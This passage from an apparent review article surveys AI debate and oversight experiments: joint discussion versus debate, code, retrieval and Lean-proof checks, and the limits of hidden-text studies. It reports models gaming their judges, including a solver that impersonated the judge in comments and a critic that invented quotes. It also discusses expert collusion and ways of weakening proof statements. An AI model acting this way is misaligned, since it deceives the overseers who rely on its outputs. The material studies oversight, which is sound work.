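The study tests what happens when an expert can concede. It doesn't compare chosen sides with assigned ones, because both formats start from answers the experts hold. In one debate, the experts had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7 and name the correct intermediate result. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. By the fourth round, GPT-4o had admitted that this solution was valid, but it still had to defend its own answer of 6.

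Two weak models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, judged the results. In a third condition, they read a case from each expert, but the experts did not respond to each other.

| Experts | Stronger expert alone | Separate cases | Debate | Joint discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.4% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 64.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
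| Average | 64.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Without help, the judges were right only 19.6 percent of the time. Joint discussion beat debate in ten of the 12 combinations of experts, judge and question set, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Debate did slightly worse than choosing between the two experts' answers at random.

However, always trusting the stronger expert would have been more accurate on average than either format. Claude and Kimi were each the stronger expert in their pair on all three question sets, so a developer could have identified them from questions with known answers. With GPT-4o and Claude, reading separate cases also worked better than joint discussion.

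Joint discussion might therefore have succeeded only because the weaker expert usually deferred to the stronger one. To test this, Jiang and colleagues dropped questions until each expert was right about half the time. Joint discussion still won 11 of the 12 comparisons, with an average accuracy of 58.8 percent against 42.4 percent for debate. Trusting either expert alone would now give about 50 percent, so the discussions seem to have moved the experts slightly towards the correct answers.

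The advantage of joint discussion over debate also depended on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude as the experts, joint discussion was 6.3 points better for the weakest judges but about three points worse for stronger ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from opposing arguments.

### When both experts are wrong

The strongest objection to joint discussion is that the judge hears no opposing argument when the experts share an error or collude. Two experts who are each wrong on 10 percent of questions will both be wrong on only 1 percent if their errors are independent, but on 10 percent if they make exactly the same errors. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may be closer to the second case.

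Jiang and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they removed every question on which both experts were wrong. But their results suggest the judge would rarely notice. The experts came to agree on about 98 percent of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. More than a third of the discussions ended with the wrong answer, even though one expert had started with the right one.

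The study also doesn't test collusion. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are generally honest, and argue that a dishonest expert would threaten debate and joint discussion similarly. But the incentives differ, because an expert in a zero-sum debate gains by exposing its opponent's lie. If developers instead rewarded two experts whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, experts with a judge like GPT-4o-mini would earn the reward by agreeing on almost anything. Still, an opponent's objections do little to help a judge who can't follow them, and the weak judges in this study did no better than chance with debate.

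In the critic experiment, the critic was a copy of the proposer and shared some of its errors. It endorsed 22 percent of the wrong answers in the Gemini pairing, 27 percent with the larger Qwen model, 37 percent with the smaller one, 51 percent with Claude and 53 percent with gpt-oss. These shared errors are ordinary oversights. Elasky and colleagues didn't train the models on the judge's verdicts, so their results don't show whether a proposer and critic would learn to hide each other's errors.

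An assigned opponent would attack all of those answers, but it would attack the right answers too. Between 26 and 40 percent of the proposers' answers were wrong, so an opponent who always objected would have been right only that often. When critics could choose whether to object, between 67 and 97 percent of their objections were to wrong answers. A free critic's decision to object is therefore evidence that the answer is wrong, even before the judge reads the objection.

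A designer could let the critic choose first and assign an opponent only when the critic agrees with the proposer. Neither study tested this, and it would make the judge's job difficult. The Gemini critic agreed with 70 percent of the proposer's answers, and 88 percent of those were right. The judge would again be checking answers that are usually right, and would need very strong evidence to reject one.

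## Checks other than quotation: code, retrieval and formal proof

A quote checker helps only when the dispute is about a text. Debaters who disagree about a program, a public fact or a theorem need other tools, and each tool settles only part of the dispute.

| Check | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Running code | The program gave this output on this input | Whether the output is right, and what happens on other inputs |
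| Retrieval | This page contains these words | Whether the page is right, and what other pages say |
| Formal proof | A formal statement follows from accepted axioms | Whether the statement captures the question |

### A failing input

Suppose a debater claims that this function returns the largest number in a list:

1. Set the answer to 0.
2. Go through the list. Whenever a number is larger than the answer, make it the new answer.
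3. Return the answer.

The opponent submits the list −5, −2. A tool that neither debater controls runs the function and shows the judge that it returned 0. The judge only has to notice that 0 isn't in the list, without reading the code or understanding why it failed.

The first debater can still object that the input is unfair. If the function is meant to find the highest price in a shop, negative numbers may never occur. The judge then has to check whether the task allows them, which running the code can't show.

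*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a similar procedure for a single AI verifier. The verifier receives a problem and a candidate program, and can run its own tests. It then submits a verdict, a description of any suspected fault, and a short program that prints one input. If it accepts the candidate, it leaves the last part empty, because no single input can show that a program is correct.

### Defending a correct program

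The debater defending the function could run it on a thousand lists of positive numbers and get the right answer every time, because the function fails only when every number is negative.

Random tests are harder to rig. Suppose each list contains ten whole numbers from −10 to 10. The chance that a random list is entirely negative is (10/21)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,668. The chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the mistake is

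(1 − 1/1,668)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55.

The faulty function is therefore more likely than not to pass all the tests. Testing all of the roughly 17 trillion possible lists would settle the matter, but it would take 193 days at a million tests per second. An honest debater defending a correct function can likewise show the judge only a long series of passes.

The tool does protect that debater against invented faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained models at OpenAI to criticise code for human reviewers. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63 percent of cases. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead reviewers. If critics had to submit a failing input, a reviewer could run the code on it and dismiss many of these false reports.

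Debate itself can also be better at catching wrong answers than at recognizing right ones. *VeRA* (2026) compared it with a single GPT-5.2 judge on 195 candidate answers to 58 problems. Over three runs, debate reduced the average number of wrong answers accepted from 24.7 to 3.0 and of right answers rejected from 27.7 to 21.0. Debate used up to 25 model calls per answer instead of one, so the extra checking may explain some of the gain. The comparison doesn't show what any particular tool contributed.

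### Experiments on code

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have let opposed debaters run code before a judge and compared accuracy with and without the tool. The closest studies test either debates about code or critics with tools.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce on a given input. Running the function would have settled the debate immediately. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers to easy questions.

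In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse a plausible argument anyway. On the coding tasks, a failing input for each program would have given judges a reason to reject both.

In the later experiments with a critic, judges had to work through examples in writing. Elasky and colleagues examined cases where the proposer and critic agreed that a program was correct, but the judge rejected it after reading the full debate. The judge tended to invent a counterexample and often made an arithmetic mistake while working through it. Running the program on that input would have exposed the mistake.

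Tests can be wrong too. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, another collection of programming tasks, the arguments revealed tests that didn't match the task descriptions. A program could meet its task description and still fail such a test.

*INDICT* (2024) gave two critics web search and a code interpreter, but their role was to advise the model writing the code, not to argue before a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge's instructions state that nobody can run code, search or use a calculator. The judge must also reject any mathematical solution that relies on an advanced outside result without proving it, since the debater may have made the result up. An honest debater can therefore lose for citing a real theorem without proof, even though a search tool might have confirmed it.

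### Retrieved sources

With retrieval, a debater writes a search query, receives passages and cites some of them to the judge. Software can confirm that a page contains a passage, but the page may be wrong or out of date. A debater can also keep searching until it finds a page that supports its answer.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o debaters reference sources to cite. The debaters argued for and against claims about COVID-19 over three rounds, and human judges could question them. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. The judges also assessed consultancies for comparison.

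| Format | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Sessions averaged about 11 minutes, so the debates took roughly 82 hours of judging. Both formats used sources, so the 10-point difference in final accuracy reflects the value of an opponent. Citations alone did little to protect judges from being misled. In the 140 consultancies where the judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge still had the right answer at the end only 49.3 percent of the time.

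Some automated fact-checking systems also combine debate with retrieval. In *Debating Truth* (2025), debaters argue about claims from AVeriTeC before a moderator. The paper tests the system with evidence collected by people and with evidence retrieved automatically, to measure the effect of poor retrieval. *Tool-MAD* (2026) gives two debaters different search tools but tells them to seek consensus, and the judge rules only if they fail to agree. It doesn't reward either debater for exposing an unreliable source.

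*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) offers the best comparison of how people check facts with and without evidence, although it did not involve debaters. It tested people on claims about which an AI assistant was unsure. When the assistant's judgement was correct, people who saw only its evidence and search results were right 79.3 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for people without help. When its judgement was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference. Some other forms of assistance helped more when the assistant was right but did more harm when it was wrong.

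Retrieved evidence can also help people resist a bad argument. In a fact-checking study described in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

### Formal proofs

A debater defending a program can use a formal proof to cover every input at once, which tests can't do. Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has a small core program that checks each step. If the proof passes, the judge doesn't need to follow it.

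The judge still has to read what the proof establishes. The faulty function from earlier satisfies this statement:

> For every non-empty list of positive numbers, the function returns the largest number.

Lean would accept a correct proof of this, although the original claim was about all lists. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) identifies such narrowing as a common failure when AI systems translate claims into Lean. A statement can also be true because no list meets its conditions, such as one about non-empty lists whose numbers are all both positive and negative.

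*AIProver* (2026) therefore leaves a judge to decide whether the Lean version matches the original claim and argument. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes one way to check whether the Lean code matches the claim. The system first removes the comments from the code, since an AI wrote them and they could mislead the judge. It then runs four comparisons. In two, a model translates the code back into ordinary language without seeing the original claim, and in the other two, a model compares the code with the claim directly. Each pair uses different models, and a final judge reviews any discrepancies.

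Debaters who can edit a proof file might cheat by weakening the statement, adding a convenient axiom or leaving a gap. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes a system that prevents this by freezing the statement, allowing only approved axioms and rejecting incomplete proofs. Its proofs are about Lean translations of Rust programs, so they apply to the original programs only if the translations behave the same way. The researchers therefore test the two versions against each other.

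A missing proof doesn't show that a claim is false. As *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) points out, the search for a proof can run out of time even when the statement is true, and translating a problem into formal language can change its meaning. To win, an opponent should therefore have to prove the opposite or give a counterexample.

Debate could help with the part that Lean leaves to a judge. In the example above, the opponent only has to point to the word "positive". But no published experiment appears to have had opposing debaters submit formal proofs to a judge.

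### Accepting a claim only after enough checks

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a rule for a person questioning a single model, as in consultancy. The person rejects a claim if any check fails and accepts it only after enough checks have passed. Explanations can guide the person's questions but don't count as evidence. This is stricter than most debates, where a judge can accept a claim because the argument sounds convincing.

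Let *q* be the greatest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and *c* the least chance that the person performs the check correctly. The greatest chance that a false claim passes is then

*b* = 1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The evidence starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/*b*. To limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 5 percent, the person waits until the evidence reaches 1/0.05, or 20.

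One example is a claim that multiplying two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, gives a third table, *C*. The person chooses a random column *t* of zeros and ones, then checks whether *A*(*Bt*) equals *Ct*. If *C* is wrong, this exposes the error at least half the time, however the model answers, so *q* is 1/2. Zhang and colleagues assume that the person performs each check correctly slightly more than 99 percent of the time and that an honest model answers adequately 99 percent of the time. The bounds then work out as follows:

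| Checks passed | Greatest chance a false claim gets this far | Evidence | Least chance a true claim gets this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.4% | 2.0 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 25.4% | 3.9 | 96.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 7.8 | 94.7% |
| 4 | 6.5% | 15.5 | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 30.7 | 91.1% |

The person accepts after the fifth pass. More checks would make it even harder for a false claim to pass, but would give a true claim more chances to fail because of a mistake.

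Multiplying the tables directly would be an exact check, but Zhang and colleagues assume a person would do it correctly only 93.8 percent of the time. The chance of accepting a false claim could then be as high as 6.2 percent, above the 5 percent target. If they assume the multiplication is half as demanding, the direct check meets the target. The advantage of smaller checks therefore depends on how reliably people perform each task, which the researchers have not measured.

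### Follow-up questions

A person who chooses questions in response to the model's answers may follow it away from the error. The bound remains valid under these conditions:

- The claim and the records used to check it stay fixed. If the model revises its answer, the review starts again.
- Before each round, the person fixes the probability of asking a reference question, such as one drawn at random from a complete list. The model sees the question but not how the person chose it.
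- The reference question has a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model has said before.
- The person's minimum reliability also holds after any earlier exchange, even if the model gives accurate answers in a confusing form.

If the reference question comes up with probability *λ* and exposes a false claim with probability at least *ρ*, then *q* = 1 − *λρ*. The other questions can depend on the conversation in any way, but the calculation assumes that they expose no false claims.

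The rounds don't have to be independent. When a claim is false, each check either reduces the evidence to zero or raises it by an amount small enough that its expected value never increases. Since the evidence starts at 1, its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

This protection can require an impractical number of checks. Zhang and colleagues describe a conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two places at once. If the person checks one random requirement per round with 90 percent reliability, the schedule needs 332 passes to be accepted. If only a fifth of the questions are random, it needs 1,663. Checking all 100 requirements once would be much quicker.

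An honest opponent in a debate could point straight to a clash, but would have to find it first. Random checks provide a guarantee even when nobody knows where the error is. A designer could combine the two, though there appear to be no published experiments on this.

No one has tested the acceptance rule either. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one language model questions another, including runs from *Trust but Verify* (2026). On 198 hard science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 101 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 151 correct initial answers without revision, and 7 of its 47 wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25.0 percent of the correct answers and 32.1 percent of the wrong ones. The questioning model used neither the prescribed checks nor the evidence threshold, so these results don't test the error bound.

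## What hidden-text experiments show about real oversight

Debate's most successful experiments relied on hidden stories and verified quotes. Part of that success came from the quotes, and few real supervisors will have evidence that reliable, so debate may do worse in practice than these experiments suggest.

### Why a hidden story may be too easy a test

The debaters in these experiments were experts only because they could read the story. Khan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their study, since future models may also reason better than their supervisors. In the debate about "The Cool War", the honest debater only had to show the judge the passage about the invoice, which the judge then understood as well as the debater did. A lay judge can read every step of a chemist's argument and still find it unclear, which is why Barnes and colleagues preferred physics problems to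 hidden texts.

In hidden-text experiments, a few sentences from the story can settle the question. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. This gave them a reliable answer key but removed questions on which people could read all the evidence and still disagree.

The story is also complete and always right about its own events. If it says Pashkov left the invoice in a car, he did. A scientific paper may be wrong, and a later paper may contradict it. Khan and colleagues leave open how well their approach would work if debaters had to draw on the published literature instead of one short story.

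Experts also know many things that they can't quote. Khan and colleagues note that no tool can easily cite or verify the knowledge AI models absorb during training. Bowman's group helped build GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, to test debate on this kind of expertise. Scientists from other fields do poorly on these questions even after searching the web for half an hour or more. One question describes a reaction that produces a bright yellow compound. Bowman guesses that many papers about such compounds never mention their colour, so a chemist who recognised the compound might struggle to find a source.

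Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a rival story. The danger is probably greatest with fiction, because the judge can check claims about an unseen story only against what the debaters have revealed. A false claim about the real world would also have to fit with everything else the judge knows.

### What hidden texts are good for

Irving and colleagues suggested replacing a debater who "thinks better" with one who "knows more" because the AI systems of 2018 were weak. The design still has advantages now that models are far more capable.

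Hidden text gives experimenters an answer key they can trust. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that machine-generated answer keys were often wrong in tests of debate on code, logic and mathematics. The researchers abandoned several problem sets for this reason, including BigCodeBench and APPS. Their models had already mastered others, such as ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, which left few mistakes for a judge to catch.

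Using a story also keeps the judge's prior knowledge from affecting the result. Khan and colleagues used science fiction mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, which their human judges were unlikely to have read. The stories are available online, so Bowman's group had to keep its judges off the internet.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that hiding information from the judge leaves its reasoning abilities intact. Experimenters can therefore use the most capable model available as the judge, as Khan and colleagues did. That judge's wrong answers are less likely to result from failing to follow the argument. With weaker judges, Khan and colleagues often got confusing results.

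Irving and colleagues also thought that debate itself requires evidence the judge can trust. Some questions come with too much material for the judge to examine. Their example is whether a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky supports cosmic inflation, a theory about the early universe. The debaters would show the judge small regions of the picture, which helps only if they can't fake those regions.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* lists summaries of long documents and of coding agents' records among the tasks that most need better oversight. Hidden-text experiments are close to the real situation for these tasks. A supervisor might understand any single entry in an agent's record but have no time to read them all, and software could check a quote against the file. The objection that hidden-text experiments don't resemble real oversight is much stronger for questions in science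 or mathematics, where a judge can see everything the debaters see and still not know the answer.

### Early tests without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues tried debates without hidden texts before they settled on stories. In one experiment, GPT-4 debaters argued over questions from MMLU, a test of school and college subjects, with Claude 2, a weaker model, as the judge. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered the questions directly. Khan and colleagues suspected that it couldn't weigh the arguments well enough, and recommended trying again with later models.

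They also used GPT-4 as both debaters and judge on ten collections of questions. Debate was less accurate than GPT-4 alone on every one except TruthfulQA. The comparison was demanding because they prompted the single model in several ways and used its best result. For GPQA, they report only an impression that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case.

Kenton and colleagues also found little benefit on such tasks in 2024. More recent studies have used much stronger debaters.

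### Scientific claims with no text to quote

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. One pair is about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. The debaters argued without a hidden text. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, so the judge read at most 600 words.

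Each person judged only one session, choosing a statement before reading the session and again afterwards. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In one version, the final question was about a different claim on the same topic, to test whether people had changed their broader beliefs.

| Format | Correct before | Correct after | *p* |
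|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Debate, then a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |

Debate therefore helped people even though they had no verified quotes. Judges in the main debate condition began below 50 percent accuracy, so a debate that merely confused them into guessing would also have raised their accuracy, to about 50 percent. But they finished 7.6 points above chance and about 9 points above the judges who heard a single consultant. The researchers say the benefit carried over to related claims, but a *p*-value of 1.0 gives no statistical support for that.

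The debaters in this experiment still differed from the judges largely in what they knew. Claude knew facts about aviation history that the judges didn't, and the judges had to decide whether to believe it. The experiment removed the certified evidence, but it didn't test whether judges can follow difficult reasoning.

Experimenters want to keep prior knowledge out because debate can correct few errors, and can introduce many, when a judge already knows most of the answers. For example, the AI judges GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each chose the right statement about 85 percent of the time before seeing a debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90 percent (*p* = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79 percent (*p* = 0.068).

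### Mathematics with a weaker judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* comes closer to testing a gap in skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 66.7 percent of the test problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that level and soon surpassed the judge.

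In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, arguing in at most 150 words that a solution was wrong. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, then gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured the solver, the solver earned a reward of 0.75 and the critic earned 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress. They mainly tracked how many new problems the solver got right, not how often the judge was right.

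| What determined the solver's reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who read only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also read a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Adding a critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by adding comments that impersonated it. It was doing this about 90 percent of the time by 30 percent of the way through training, and its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak.

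No tool certified evidence in these debates, but the judge could check the mathematics itself. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic learned to bluff, routinely making up quotes, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the problem and the solution. A quote checker could have caught the fake quotes, so certified quotes can be useful even when nothing is hidden from the judge. Letting the solver answer the critique partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

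A critic who knows the truth may still fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained critics with the correct answers. The critics learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but improved only slowly at persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Hidden-text experiments are less likely to reveal this problem, because a judge who reads as well as the debaters can often recognise the decisive passage once someone quotes it.

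The success of this training also depended on the length limit. In early trials without one, the critic wrote much longer critiques and won almost every debate. The researchers also summarise a similar study by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which debate training made the solver more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections.

The judge's ability also matters in studies without hidden texts. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when the judge checked its claims, and Jiang and colleagues found that the weakest judges did better when the experts could settle their differences first. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that in debates on TruthfulQA, judges did better as their general capability rose, while the debaters' performance stayed constant. But a more capable judge can also answer more questions without help, so this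 trend alone doesn't show how much the debate contributed.

### Separating debate from certified evidence

An experiment could measure the two effects separately by giving judges the same questions with one expert or two, and with or without a quote checker. Suppose judge accuracy came out as follows (the figures are invented):

| | One expert | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes without labels | 52% | 58% |
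| Quotes labelled verified or unverified | 66% | 80% |

Adding an opponent without labels gains 6 points, and adding labels with only one expert gains 14. Adding both gains 28, which is 8 more than the sum of the separate gains, perhaps because an opponent's genuine quote can refute a lie only if the judge knows the quote is genuine.

Debaters would need to be free to quote in all four conditions. When Khan and colleagues tested arguments without quotes, they removed the evidence as well as the labels, so the test couldn't show how much the labels contributed. The judge should also read the same amount in each condition. Another group of judges could read only verified passages chosen by a search tool that isn't set up to favor either answer, which would show whether debaters find better evidence than the search tool does.

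Experimenters could test whether debate helps judges who lack skill as well as judges who lack access by asking two groups about the same technical report. One group would be chemists who can't see the report, and the other would be people who can read it but know no chemistry. Without help, both groups would have to do about equally badly on the questions. If debate helped only the chemists, the hidden-text results would be a poor guide to supervising systems that reason better than people.

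The experimenters could also make the source less trustworthy by inserting false statements into some reports or removing pages. A quote checker would still verify quotes of these false statements, so the honest debater would have to persuade the judge not to believe them.

Judges should be able to decline to decide when neither debater has made a satisfactory case, as Bowman proposes. Experimenters could then count confident mistakes separately from questions the judge left open. Bowman's plan also assumes judges can practise in fields where people know the answers and then judge debates in harder fields where nobody does. He calls this a big open question. To test it, experimenters would need to train judges in one field and measure their accuracy in a harder one, using questions whose answers only the experimenters know.
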